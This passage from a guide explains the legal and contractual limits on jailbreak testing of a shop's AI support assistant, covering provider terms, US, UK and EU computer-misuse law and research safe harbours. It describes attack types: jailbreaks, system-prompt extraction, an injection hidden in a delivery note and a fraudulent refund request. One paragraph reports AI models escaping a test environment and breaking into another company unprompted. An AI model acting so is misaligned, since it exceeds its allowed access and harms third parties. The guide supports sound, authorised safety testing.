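OpenAI promises to make reasonable efforts to warn customers before suspending them, but it can act without notice where necessary. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* lists three grounds for suspension in the current agreement: a legal requirement, a violation of the agreement or policies, and the need to prevent harm. Customers can appeal a suspension they think is mistaken, but the assistant might be offline in the meantime.

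The shop couldn't expect compensation for lost sales. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, Anthropic accepts no liability for any losses from a suspension, including lost data and profits. Under OpenAI's agreement, neither side can generally claim for lost profits. One of the exceptions is a customer's breach of the usage restrictions, so an unauthorised jailbreak could expose the shop to such a claim from OpenAI. The shop also has to cover certain third-party claims against OpenAI over the shop's application.

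OpenAI normally protects API customers against claims that a model's output infringes somebody's intellectual property. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, this protection doesn't apply if the customer or its users disabled or ignored relevant safety features. Testers who publish or reuse text they obtained by jailbreaking a model therefore can't assume the provider will cover a claim.

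Some precautions take little effort. The shop can prepare a fallback, such as a contact form that appears when the model doesn't respond. Someone should watch the mailbox that receives the provider's warnings, because the account may belong to a developer who is away. The test's stop conditions should also include a warning from any supplier. Azure sometimes flags legitimate tests too, and Microsoft advises customers to respond with the authorisation and a description of the activity in scope. A tester who has both documents ready can resolve the flag faster.

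### What suppliers keep

The testers promised to delete their records 90 days after the final report, but they can't make that promise for their suppliers. OpenAI's agreement requires it to delete a customer's content within 30 days after the contract ends, except for abusive content, which includes prompts and responses that break the usage restrictions. OpenAI may keep that content and, after a suspension, disclose information about it if the law requires disclosure or if disclosure is necessary to protect someone from harm.

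A scan that obtains prohibited content therefore produces the kind of record a supplier is most likely to keep. The record could contain the shop's system prompt and details of an unrepaired fault. The testers should tell the shop this before the test, and the rules of engagement should promise deletion only of copies the testers control.

### Asking for approval

The shop should ask its model provider about the target, because it holds that contract. The testers ask the suppliers of the attacker model and the evaluator. A useful request identifies the account and the testers and gives enough detail for the provider to recognise the traffic:

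> We plan to test the staging copy of our support assistant, which uses your model under the account named below, from 7 to 11 December. A consultancy will send up to 3,000 automated messages, at no more than six a minute. It will use role-play, encodings and multi-turn techniques to try to break our own rules on refunds and customer data. It will not request content that your policies prohibit. Please confirm in writing that the consultancy may do this, and tell us whom to contact if your monitoring flags the account.

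If the shop does want to test the provider's safeguards, it should list the types of content involved and ask the provider for an explicit exception. OpenAI grants exceptions case by case, sometimes under written terms, and each covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. An exception for the shop wouldn't automatically allow the consultancy to repeat the test for its next client.

In the May 2025 agreement, the order form takes precedence over all the other documents, including the usage policies, so approval written into the order form is much safer than an email from a salesperson. If the provider doesn't answer, the shop has no approval and should limit the test to its own rules.

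Some providers approve outside red teaming. Anthropic has given US and UK government testers access to its systems, as described in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. A consultancy working for a furniture shop is unlikely to get similar access, but it could apply to a private jailbreak bounty programme if it wants to study the model itself.

A provider may invite reports of jailbreaks without approving attempts to find them. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) welcomes such reports but excludes adversarial testing of models from its scope. That exclusion also affects the policy's safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.

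### Cyber-access programmes

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026, version of 6 October) gives approved users access to Claude with fewer blocks on security work. Its Red Team Access tier covers authorised penetration tests and the development of attack tools, and only organisations can apply.

A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for a publicly listed vulnerability. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year and must publish information about its testing services. It also needs two testers with offensive security certifications and evidence of recent work. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but warns that reviews currently take longer.

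At first, approval covers only work on the firm's own systems. To work for the furniture shop, the firm needs a second approval, usually for a managed service in which the firm's staff operate Claude and the client sees only the finished results. Anthropic can remove a firm from the programme for serving clients without this approval. Anthropic also requires data retention for client work, and the firm has to tell the shop about the retention.

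Even with both approvals, the testers may not jailbreak Claude, because the Usage Policy still applies in full. The programme helps them use Claude to attack other targets, such as the refund function or the staff page that runs code from a summary. Anthropic doesn't list writing jailbreak prompts among the permitted activities, so a firm that wants to use Claude as its attacker model should ask about this in its application.

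On Anthropic's own developer platform, workspaces with Red Team Access can't use API keys, so a scanner that can log in only with a key will need changes before it can be used there.

Access through a cloud host may have further conditions. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, customers have to accept an additional safety agreement and share data with Anthropic. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models, customers can't join until a new set of safeguards becomes available.

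### Separate accounts

A separate account for the staging copy reduces the risk to the live assistant. It gives the test its own spending cap and lets the provider see which traffic comes from the test. If an automated system disables only that account, customers won't notice.

The protection is incomplete because OpenAI can suspend a customer's access to all its services, not just one account. The shop should tell the provider what the second account is for. Opening accounts to hide a test or get round usage limits would make matters worse. Anthropic prohibits using several accounts to avoid detection and using another account after a ban.

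### Harmless substitutes

For most deployers, the simplest option is to test with requests that they forbid but the model or cloud provider does not. The ten intents for the furniture shop already meet this condition, since none involves dangerous knowledge. The testers can still try every technique in the scanner and see which ones make the assistant stop following the shop's instructions.

A provider trains its model much harder against giving weapon instructions than against writing poems, so a technique that produces a poem may fail completely on a dangerous request. Testers who use a harmless substitute can therefore report that the technique defeats the shop's system prompt, but not that it defeats the provider's safety training.

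A school worried that its chatbot might describe methods of self-harm can't learn everything it needs by testing whether a jailbreak makes the chatbot write a poem. It could add its own rule that the chatbot must refer any mention of self-harm to a counsellor, then test whether a jailbreak technique suppresses the referral. A successful attempt needn't contain any dangerous information. To test whether the model would describe a method, the school needs the provider's approval.

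### Models on the testers' own computers

Testers can avoid two of the five agreements in the furniture shop's test by running the attacker model and the evaluator on their own computers. No supplier then receives the client's system prompt, and nobody can suspend an account during the overnight test. The attacks may be weaker if the testers' computers can run only a small model. The testers also have to measure a new evaluator's error rates before they rely on it.

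Testers also have to read the model's licence. Apache 2.0 and MIT don't restrict what a user may do with the model, but Meta's Llama licences include an acceptable use policy. If testers rent a cloud computer to run the model, they need to check the host's terms too.

The shop could likewise replace the target model with an open model in the staging copy of its application and test that. This would show that the refund function accepts 5,000 euros, but it would reveal little about how often jailbreaks succeed against the real assistant, because a different model refuses different requests.

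## What does the law allow, with and without the owner's permission?

A tester who breaks a provider's terms may lose an account or be sued for damages, and the test could also be a crime under computer-misuse law. In the US, the UK and the EU, whether it is a crime depends mainly on whether the tester had permission from somebody entitled to give it. Testing the furniture shop's own assistant is normally lawful in all three if the testers follow the signed rules of engagement. Without permission, the law is unsettled in the US, varies between EU countries and offers researchers little protection in the UK. This is general information, not legal advice, and anyone planning a test should ask a lawyer in the country concerned.

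### Authorisation in US law

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Act makes it unlawful to obtain information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. "Protected computer" covers practically every computer connected to the internet. Victims, including companies, can also sue without a prosecutor's involvement, usually if they have lost at least 5,000 dollars within a year.

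For years, courts disagreed about people who were allowed to use a system but used it for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court decided the question on 3 June 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money, although his department allowed such searches only for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access. A person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Van Buren was entitled to use the database, regardless of his motive for the search.

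The Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down. In a footnote, it left open whether only technical barriers count or limits in a contract or policy count too. This matters for jailbreak testing because many of an assistant's restrictions are only sentences in a system prompt or terms of use.

### The Justice Department's policy

On 19 May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. They have to avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to make such systems or their users safer. Looking for flaws to extort money from the owner doesn't qualify.

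The policy is an instruction to prosecutors and doesn't change the law. The department can withdraw it, state prosecutors can ignore it, and companies can still sue.

It also covers only security research. A researcher who tries to get a refund on another customer's order is investigating a security flaw, but one who measures how often the assistant makes racist remarks probably isn't. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that tests for discrimination, toxicity or inaccuracy may fall outside the existing protections.

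HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other organisations, has tried to get the policy extended. Its *Public Policy* page lists an April 2024 request to the Justice Department for a charging policy that protects independent research into the trustworthiness of AI. After a copyright ruling that October, the Center reported that the department was exploring protections for people who disclose flaws in AI. But in late 2025, HackerOne (2025) told the White House's science office that the government had not yet extended protection to this wider research.

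### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* is broader than the CFAA in some respects. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function in order to gain access to a program or data, if they know the access is unauthorised. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the person caused damage, got past a security measure or obtained anything. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

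A person's access is unauthorised if they have no right to control that access and no consent from anyone who does. Signed permission from anyone else therefore doesn't authorise a test. The shop can consent to a test of its assistant, but the agency that designed its website can't unless the shop has given it that power.

UK law also comes closer to answering the question the US Supreme Court left open. In 1999, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered the case of an American Express employee who had opened customer accounts not assigned to her. Her computer let her open them, but the Lords held that this didn't make the access authorised, so an instruction can limit access even without a technical barrier.

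The Act has no defence for research in the public interest. It is also an offence under the Act to supply a tool believing that somebody will probably use it to commit a computer-misuse offence. People who publish scanners therefore have a reason to document the tools' legitimate uses.

### Plans to reform the UK Act

The UK government has promised researchers a defence under the Computer Misuse Act but hasn't yet introduced one. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, made the promise on 3 December 2025, according to Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025). In February 2026, members of Parliament debated amendments to another bill that would have made the government review the Act, including one that would have set a 12-month deadline for reviewing the need for a defence (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). Computer Weekly reported that the King's Speech of 13 May then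 placed the reform in a planned National Security Bill. The latest update from the CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for reform, still describes that bill as "forthcoming" (*Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*).

The defence may be very narrow. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* (May 2026) cites unnamed people briefed on the proposals, who said the defence would cover only scans of internet-facing systems and that researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability. Researchers would also have to do the work personally, be British and hold an accreditation that only about 300 people have. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

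Such a defence would be almost useless for jailbreak testing. Sending adversarial prompts probably goes beyond scanning, and a tester who has to stop at the first success can't repeat the attack 20 times to measure its reliability. It is also unclear whether testers who let an attacker model write the prompts would be doing the work personally. According to The Record, the proposals don't address AI tools that test systems on their own.

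For now, researchers have to rely on the discretion of prosecutors. One researcher told The Record that they raised concerns with a senior police officer after entering a criminal's network. The officer told them not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. The officer may well be right, but a consultancy can't use that kind of reassurance as evidence for an insurer.

### EU rules

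EU member states have their own computer-misuse laws, which must meet the minimum set by Directive 2013/40/EU. They must make it a crime to intentionally access an information system "without right" by getting past a security measure, at least when the case isn't minor.

The directive's recitals, which explain its aims but don't create rules of their own, give testing on the owner's behalf as an example of access without criminal intent. They also state that breaking a user policy or terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability. However, member states can adopt stricter rules than the directive requires, so testers have to check national law.

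Protection for uninvited researchers also depends on the country. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) summarises a CyberUp report that lists Belgium, France, Germany, Malta and Portugal among the countries with legal protections. Portugal's 2025 decree recognises that some security work takes place without explicit permission. Researchers may act only to find vulnerabilities, which they must report immediately. They must also avoid harmful methods, such as installing malware, and delete any data within ten days after the problem is dealt with.

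These protections may not apply in other countries. If a researcher in Lisbon attacks a shop whose server is in another country, that country's prosecutors may apply their own law.

### Can a prompt in a public chat box be unauthorised access?

The shop invites the public to message its assistant, so an ordinary question is clearly authorised. It is much less clear whether the wording of a message can turn permitted use into unauthorised access. Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, examine different types of prompt injection under US law. The legal risk differs between types because it depends largely on what the researcher obtains.

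If a researcher gets the shop's assistant to write a poem about autumn, a US prosecution for it would probably fail. The best argument that this is legal under the CFAA comes from Van Buren v. United States. Anyone may use the chat, and the model made the poem up, so the researcher didn't take it from a forbidden part of the shop's computer. The researcher broke only a rule about what the assistant is for, much as Van Buren broke a rule about what the database was for.

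The researcher faces more legal risk in the UK. Using a program counts as access to it under the Computer Misuse Act, so a prosecutor could argue that asking for a poem was unauthorised access because the shop had consented only to questions about orders. A prosecution over a poem seems unlikely, but the wording of the Act could allow one. In an EU country that follows the directive closely, the prosecutor would also have to show that the researcher got past a security measure. A guardrail might count as one, but a sentence in the system prompt is less likely to.

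Extracting the system prompt is riskier, because the shop meant to keep that text private. The researcher could reply that the shop put it into every conversation and only told the model not to repeat it. The footnote in Van Buren left open whether such an instruction counts as a gate.

The shop might also rely on trade secret law. Kilpatrick Townsend, a US law firm, explains that a system prompt may be a trade secret if it is valuable because it is secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. Reverse engineering is normally a lawful way to learn a trade secret. No court has definitively decided whether prompt injection counts as reverse engineering, but the firm thinks a court would more likely treat prompt injection as an improper means.

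Obtaining another customer's order comes closest to ordinary hacking. The researcher knows that the data belongs to somebody else, and a missing ownership check in the shop's code doesn't clearly amount to permission. In the best-known US case on this point, Andrew Auernheimer and a partner collected more than 100,000 email addresses of iPad owners from an AT&T website by trying different numbers in a web address that required no password. A jury convicted Auernheimer in 2012. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state, so it never ruled on whether the access was authorised.

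The researcher has a stronger legal position if the application requires no login. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states (the Ninth Circuit) found that the CFAA's ban on access without authorisation probably doesn't apply to web pages open to everyone. A chat box on a public page resembles such a page, but one behind a customer login doesn't, especially if the researcher uses the chat box to reach someone else's account.

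A researcher who receives a cease-and-desist letter from the shop should stop testing. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), as Jones Day explains, the Ninth Circuit held that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords, and that continuing after such a letter is unauthorised access. Opening a new account to continue would make matters worse, since it suggests that the researcher knew permission had ended.

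### Hidden instructions and refunds

An instruction hidden in a delivery note is harder to classify, because the researcher writes it in a field that any customer can use. *Ignore Prior Instructions* argues that indirect prompt injection is hard to fit within the CFAA, which Congress wrote with human intruders in mind.

Another part of the Act may fit better. It covers people who knowingly send information or commands and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. Damage includes harm to the integrity of data, so a hidden instruction that changed other customers' orders could qualify, even if the researcher never opened anyone's account. This argument rests on the Act's wording and is not settled law.

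Apart from any question of access, a person who gets a refund from the shop by falsely telling its assistant that a table arrived broken may have committed fraud. The UK's Fraud Act 2006 expressly covers false statements made to a machine. A researcher who immediately returned the money could argue that they hadn't acted dishonestly, but it would be much wiser not to request the refund without the shop's permission.

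### When software does the testing

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, decided on 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit considered who "accesses" a website when software does the browsing. Amazon had obtained a preliminary injunction to stop the AI agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can act for a user on Amazon's website. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court lifted the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to win. The court held that the user who gives the agent a task is the one who accesses Amazon's computers.

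According to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, this was the first federal appeals decision on AI agents and the CFAA, and it also covered California's similar law. The court described the CFAA as mainly a criminal law against hacking. That description could make judges reluctant to apply the law to unusual uses of a chat box, although the decision didn't concern jailbreaks.

The ruling is more useful to companies that make scanners than to people who run them. If the same reasoning applies, a tester who runs PyRIT against the furniture shop's server accesses that server, but Microsoft doesn't. Even this is uncertain, because the court ruled on a preliminary injunction and, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) emphasises, on the facts of that case.

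The law is harder to apply when an agent does something nobody told it to do. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) discusses the breaches by Anthropic's models and a similar incident at OpenAI, whose models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an AI software company, without direct human instruction. The CFAA requires intentional access, and it is an open question whether the company running the agent could be liable. A consultancy would face the same question if its scanner accessed another company's server without being instructed to. This is a legal reason, in addition to the practical ones, to restrict the scanner's network access.

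### The copyright ruling of 2024

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software is a copyrighted work, so researchers worried that a guardrail might count as such a measure. The Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions every three years, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office.

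In the 2024 round, researchers and their allies asked for an exemption for AI research. According to the Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), the council and a group of academics wanted it to cover good-faith research into trustworthiness as well as security and safety. The Justice Department and members of Congress also wrote to support legal protection for such research.

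The Librarian of Congress refused the proposed exemption in a rule that took effect on 28 October 2024. According to Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*, the Register concluded that an exemption wouldn't have helped because the researchers' difficulties came from the platforms' control over their own services, not from copyright law. An official told IPWatchdog that the decision was not a judgement on the merits of the research (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

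This reasoning may help researchers more than the refusal hurts them. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Copyright Office does not consider three common techniques to be circumvention under section 1201:

- using jailbreak prompts or prompt injection to get past an AI system's guardrails
- creating a new account after a ban or suspension
- getting round a limit on the number of requests

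If a company threatens to sue under section 1201 over one of these, a researcher can cite the Office's reasoning. But that reasoning isn't an exemption, and a court could disagree with it. The Center's account is also not neutral, because the Center works with the Hacking Policy Council, which had asked for this clarification. And the reasoning covers only section 1201, so opening a new account after a ban could still be a breach of contract or unauthorised access under the CFAA.

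Some tests still involve real circumvention. Suppose a company ships an encrypted model inside a phone app. The existing exemption for security research may cover a researcher who breaks the encryption to look for a security flaw, but it probably doesn't cover one who breaks it to measure racial bias.

### The next copyright rulemaking

The U.S. Copyright Office began the next round on 9 June 2026. In a notice of 28 October, it announced that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for the repair of medical devices, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Its *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) includes a petition for good-faith security research, so that exemption will probably continue until October 2030.

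The Office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. Researchers who hope for an AI exemption can check in the notice whether any class covers their work. No new exemption will take effect before October 2027, and none can permit the distribution of circumvention tools, because the Librarian has no power to grant exemptions from that ban.

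### What the owner's consent cannot cure

A client can authorise testers to access its systems, but it can't legalise content that the law forbids everyone to create or possess. The clearest example is sexual images of children. A tester who gets an image generator to produce them may have committed a serious crime, even if the aim was to check whether it would, and the client's contract is no defence. In November 2025, the UK government proposed a law to let designated organisations test AI models for this ability, which would be unnecessary if a company's consent were enough.

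Text can be illegal too. Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to record, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Authorised safety testing might well count as one, but a tester would have to raise it as a defence. Scanners store every response automatically, so a test that asks for bomb-making instructions can create such a record. Testers should leave these requests out unless a lawyer has approved them, and use a harmless substitute where one will do.

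The shop also cannot waive its customers' rights over their personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), it needs a lawful basis for letting testers see customer records and a written contract governing how the testers handle those records. If the company that supplies the evaluator will receive personal data, the shop must approve that company. Sending the data outside the EU may require further safeguards. The UK has very similar rules.

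If a jailbreak reveals a real customer's address, the shop has to decide whether this is a personal data breach. If it is, the shop generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. HackerOne notes that some privacy laws are unclear about what counts as a reportable breach. It says a clear statement authorising the research may help to distinguish a test from a reportable breach. It is simpler to fill the test accounts with invented customers, as the furniture shop did.

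### Researchers without a contract

Many people who study jailbreaks have no client. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) compared how seven developers treated such researchers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. The developers' terms of service generally prohibited the kinds of misuse that safety researchers have to imitate. Some companies promised not to sue security researchers who followed their rules, but these promises mostly didn't cover research on other harms, such as discrimination. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

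Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts. A researcher whose account closes after 50 prompts can't finish the study, even if nobody sues. Universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers, so that the developer couldn't choose only friendly ones. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI widened its own safe harbour to include some research on model safety, though its scope remained ambiguous. The comparison is now more than two years old, and several of the developers have since rewritten their terms.

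In 2025, a larger group that again included Longpre published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The paper proposed standard reports for flaws in AI systems and rules of engagement for the people who look for them. It also proposed that developers set up disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a legal safe harbour, and that a shared system pass reports to everyone affected. A shared system would be particularly useful for jailbreaks, because a prompt that works on one company's model may work on several others, whose developers won't hear about it if the researcher reports it only to the first.

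### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that companies can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it recognise good-faith AI research as authorised and promise not to take legal action over it. They also grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and support researchers if somebody else brings a claim over authorised research.

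Besides security flaws, the text covers tests of unintended outputs, safety bypasses and robustness, which HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research wasn't designed for. HackerOne recommends that a company not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, which addresses one of the complaints from 2024. It also opposes withdrawing protection afterwards because of a disagreement.

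But the safe harbour doesn't change any programme's scope. Suppose the furniture shop's bounty programme covers its website but not its assistant. If the shop adopts the safe harbour without adding the assistant to the scope, a researcher shouldn't assume that jailbreaking the assistant is allowed. They should ask the shop first and keep the written answer.

Companies must also opt in to the AI safe harbour, whereas HackerOne switches on the older one by default in new programmes. The announcement lists well-known HackerOne customers, including Anthropic, General Motors and Goldman Sachs, but neither it nor HackerOne's guide names any company that has adopted the AI version. An adopter's programme page shows a badge, which researchers should look for before they begin testing.

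The safe harbour binds only the organisation that adopts it, and covers only AI systems that the organisation owns or controls. If the furniture shop adopted it, the shop could authorise attacks on its assistant and waive its own right to sue. The shop's model provider could still suspend the researcher's account or enforce its own terms. A customer whose address the researcher obtained could still complain to a regulator, and prosecutors would decide for themselves whether to bring charges. The shop's promise to support the researcher could help in such a dispute but couldn't prevent it.

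The promise may still help the researcher in a criminal case, because computer-misuse offences depend on authorisation and a public statement that the research is authorised is good evidence of it. The evidence covers only actions that the shop had the power to authorise and that stayed within the promise's terms.

### Three testers at the same shop

Three people testing the same assistant illustrate the differences. One works for the consultancy the shop hired. Another takes part in the shop's bounty programme, whose scope includes the assistant. The third has no agreement with the shop and opens the chat box.

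| | Contracted tester | Bounty participant | Uninvited researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Signed rules of engagement | The programme's published rules | Only what the shop allows any visitor to do |
| US | Authorised within the agreed limits | Authorised within the programme's scope | Unsettled for jailbreaks; the 2022 policy restrains only federal prosecutors and covers only security research |
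| UK | The shop's consent makes the access lawful | Lawful if the rules permit that kind of access | No research defence; risk of an offence if the researcher knows that the access is unauthorised |
| EU | Generally lawful as testing on the owner's behalf | Generally lawful within the rules | Depends on the country; Portugal protects good-faith research under conditions |
| Refund of 101 euros | Yes, to a test card as agreed | Only if the rules allow it | No; it could be fraud |
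| Other people's data | Use invented data; stop if real data appears | Use own accounts; stop and report | Don't look for it; stop and report if it appears |
| Claims by the shop | Unlikely within the contract | Unlikely if there is a safe harbour | Possible |
| Claims by others | Possible | Possible | Possible |

A contracted tester is protected only within the limits of the contract. If the contract allows 20 conversations with the live assistant, the owner's consent doesn't clearly cover a twenty-first. A tester who wants to go further should get a written amendment first, because permission given afterwards may not undo an offence.

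A bug bounty participant usually has less protection than a contracted tester, mainly because nobody at the shop has agreed to the particular attack. For example, the programme's rules may permit jailbreaks but forbid automated traffic, so using a scanner could exceed the authorisation. The participant should also save a dated copy of the rules, since the shop can change them for future tests.

The uninvited researcher can reduce the risk by avoiding the shop's systems. They can run an open model on their own computer, with an imitation of the shop's system prompt and tools, without accessing anyone else's system. This is enough to study a jailbreak technique, but it can't establish whether the shop's refund function has a fault. To find that out, the researcher can ask the shop for permission to test it. If they have already found a problem by accident, it is safest to stop there and report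 it privately, without demanding payment to reveal it. Repeating the attack to measure its success rate would make the report more useful, but each repetition would be deliberate.
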